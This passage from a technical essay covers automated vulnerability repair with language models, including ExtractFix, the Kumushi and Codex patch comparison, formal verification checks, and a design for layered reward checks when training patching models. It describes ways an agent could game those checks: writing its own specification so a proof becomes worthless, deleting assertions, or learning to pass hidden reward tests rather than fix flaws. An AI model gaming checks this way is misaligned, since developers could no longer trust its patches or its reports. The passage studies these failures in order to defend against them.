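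ExtractFix's guarantee covers only the crash it started from. In the two-byte version of the note server, `out` still holds only 255 bytes. An honest client that sends 200 characters supplies 400 bytes, so its message satisfies the new condition and the copy writes past the end of `out`. The patch doesn't prevent this illegal write because the template described only the illegal read.

Using such conditions to judge other systems' patches would raise further problems. The buffer template requires an access to stay inside the allocated memory, so it would accept a patch that merely made the buffer bigger or refused every message. The template for a failed assertion is the assertion itself. A scorer that kept the original assertion could catch a patch that deleted it, but not one that made it true by changing a variable just beforehand.

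The method is also hard to apply to large programs. ExtractFix relies on symbolic execution, which runs a program with symbols instead of actual values and works out which values would lead down each path. Hu and colleagues note that the number of paths can grow too fast to explore. When Wang and colleagues tried LoopRepair, a newer tool that uses the same symbolic-execution engine, the engine compiled only 68 of their 178 programs and gave usable results on five.

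Another option is to infer the condition from examples. In *Program Vulnerability Repair via Inductive Inference*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022) tried this on 39 vulnerabilities and repaired significantly more of them than two tools that derived conditions symbolically. But an inferred condition can fail on an input unlike the examples, so it gives a weaker guarantee than a symbolically derived one.

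### Looking for the root cause without a proof

Kumushi, which Wang and colleagues presented in May 2026, also tries to trace the crash back to its origin, but it relies on a language model for the reasoning. It first fuzzes the PoV for 12 hours to collect other inputs that crash the program. Then it records which functions run on those inputs, adds functions connected to the crash through the code, and ranks them all by the strength of the evidence. The model receives the top 20 before it writes a patch.

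A flaw in libsndfile, an audio library, shows how this can help. The library decodes certain sound files in blocks and assumes that the data in each block divides evenly among the channels. A malicious file can declare a block size that breaks this assumption, causing the decoder to write past the end of a buffer. Kumushi ranked the function that reads the block size first, and its patch rejected such files there. Codex had worked out the same rule in its reasoning, but dropped it after reading more of the surrounding code and instead guarded each write in the decoder.

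Reviewers judged that 129 of Kumushi's 152 patches (85%) repaired the root cause, compared with 119 of Codex's 153 (78%). That difference alone could be due to chance, but the reviewers also favoured Kumushi when they directly compared patches for the same bugs. Model usage cost an average of $4.02 per bug for Kumushi and $0.86 for Codex.

Kumushi's method fails when neither the data flow nor the recorded runs lead back to the mistake. In another mruby bug, the compiler wrote faulty bytecode that crashed the virtual machine much later. Kumushi added a guard at the point of the crash. Codex wrote a tool to translate the bytecode into readable instructions, found that the instructions were misaligned by one byte, and repaired the compiler.

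### Which properties can be proved

Who supplies the specification for a proof depends on the property.

| Property | Who supplies the statement |
|---|---|
| The program never reads outside a buffer or divides by zero | The makers of the checking tool, from the rules of the language |
| An assertion never fails | The developers who wrote the assertion |
| Unpacking an archive never writes outside the chosen folder | Someone who writes down the security rule |
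| `range(9.9, '0')` returns the right list | Someone who turns the documentation into a formal definition |

Only the first two are usually available for a new flaw without extra work. They suit the memory errors that fuzzers find, but they don't describe the features that a patch should preserve.

Some recent systems have a language model write the patch and a separate tool check it. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes one that uses ESBMC, a program that searches for runs in which code breaks a safety rule. When ESBMC finds such a run, the model receives the line number and type of error and writes a patch, and ESBMC checks the new version. This check is much stronger than replaying a PoV because it covers many inputs at once. But tools of this kind often follow each loop only a limited number of times, so a clean result may not cover longer runs.

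Models can also write much larger proofs. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) used Claude Code to write and verify more than thirty published algorithms in Dafny, a language in which programmers state what each function requires and guarantees. They included a famously intricate test of whether a network stays connected after losing any two points. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI agents that write verified security software in SPARK, a form of the Ada language designed for proofs. But a new program in a language built for verification is easier to verify than a patch to an old C project. The Dafny algorithms also had published descriptions, and people reviewed the work.

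An agent that writes its own specification can make a proof worthless. On the note server, it could leave the faulty copy in place and declare that `read_note` requires `n <= msg_size - 1`. The function would then be provably safe for every caller that meets the requirement, but `handle_message` passes on whatever an attacker sends. A checker would report the problem if it also verified `handle_message`. A training check should therefore verify the whole program and keep the specification where the agent can't edit it. The Dafny study likewise found that proving the individual steps was not enough, because the complete program also had to pass under Dafny's standard settings.

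The main obstacle is still the effort of writing specifications. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026), turning real code into statements that a prover can check still takes a lot of work, because the code has complex control flow and implicit state. The paper's system instead reasons about a separately built model of the program, so its conclusions hold for the real code only as far as the model matches it.

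### Combining the checks in training

Developers who train a model on old flaws can use the official fixes to prepare better checks, as long as the model never sees those fixes. Most of this work happens once per flaw, and the results can be reused for every attempt to patch it. PATCHBENCH's fuzzing took 20 minutes per flaw, or about 330 machine-hours for 1,000 flaws.

For each flaw, the designer could prepare a reference patch that someone has inspected, a set of harmless inputs with the reference version's outputs, and the developers' tests, except any that depend on details a good patch could change. If a tool can prove that the reported memory error is gone, that result can count toward the reward too.

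The PoVs need more care. It would be a mistake to use them all in the same way, so they should go into three groups:

- **Open PoVs**, which the agent can run while it works.
- **Reward PoVs**, which the agent can't see but which its final patch must block.
- **Audit PoVs**, which never affect the reward and only measure the results.

The audit group is necessary because hidden inputs stop being independent evidence once they determine the reward. Training favours patches that pass them, even if the model never reads the inputs. If rewards rise but the patches block no larger a share of the audit PoVs, the model is probably learning to pass the scored tests rather than to fix vulnerabilities.

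The three groups should contain different kinds of attack, because a random split of a fuzzer's output would put near-copies of the same input in all of them. For the plexus-utils flaw, for example, the agent could see attacks that use ordinary `../` paths, while attacks that reach a neighbouring folder with a similar name stay in a hidden group. Keeping some whole projects out of training also makes sense, to test whether the model can repair unfamiliar code.

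The reward could then be a longer version of the earlier product:

R = build × open PoVs blocked × reward PoVs blocked × tests passed × outputs match

Each extra factor can also reject correct patches. If each of the five wrongly rejected 3% of correct patches, independently of the others, about 14% of correct patches would receive no reward. Before using a check, the designer should therefore try it on the reference patch and on several correct patches written in other ways. Attempts with an unclear result, such as a different reply to a malformed input, are better left out of training, as with inconclusive PoV runs.

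An attacking agent is too expensive to run on every patch. P2PATCH's additional stages cost about $1.64 per flaw, so running them once on all 8,000 patches from the earlier example (eight attempts at each of 1,000 flaws) would cost about $13,000. Attacking only one accepted patch per flaw would cost about $1,640. Any confirmed bypass could be added to the reward PoVs for later attempts if the reference patch blocks it or a person agrees that it exploits the same flaw.

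People can then audit a sample. At the 16 minutes per patch that Wang and colleagues report, one reviewer would need more than 2,100 hours to read all 8,000 patches but 53 hours to read 200. If 20 of 200 randomly chosen accepted patches were wrong, the true share would probably lie between 7% and 15%. If none were wrong, the true share would probably be below 1.5%, by the rule of three. The designer should repeat the audit during training, because the share of wrong patches can rise along with the reward. Two or three reviewers per patch would be better than one, given how often Wang and colleagues' reviewers disagreed.

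A separate sample can target patches that may use known tricks. Wang and colleagues note that many symptom fixes have recognisable features, such as changing only code near the crash. Deleted assertions and much larger buffers are also easy to search for. These signs can help select patches to read, but a reward that automatically penalised them would also penalise good repairs, since the crash site is often the right place to edit.

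When reviewers find a wrong patch, they can try to write a PoV or test that rejects it and confirm that the reference patch passes. If they can't write one that also accepts other correct patches, the flaw is better left out of training.
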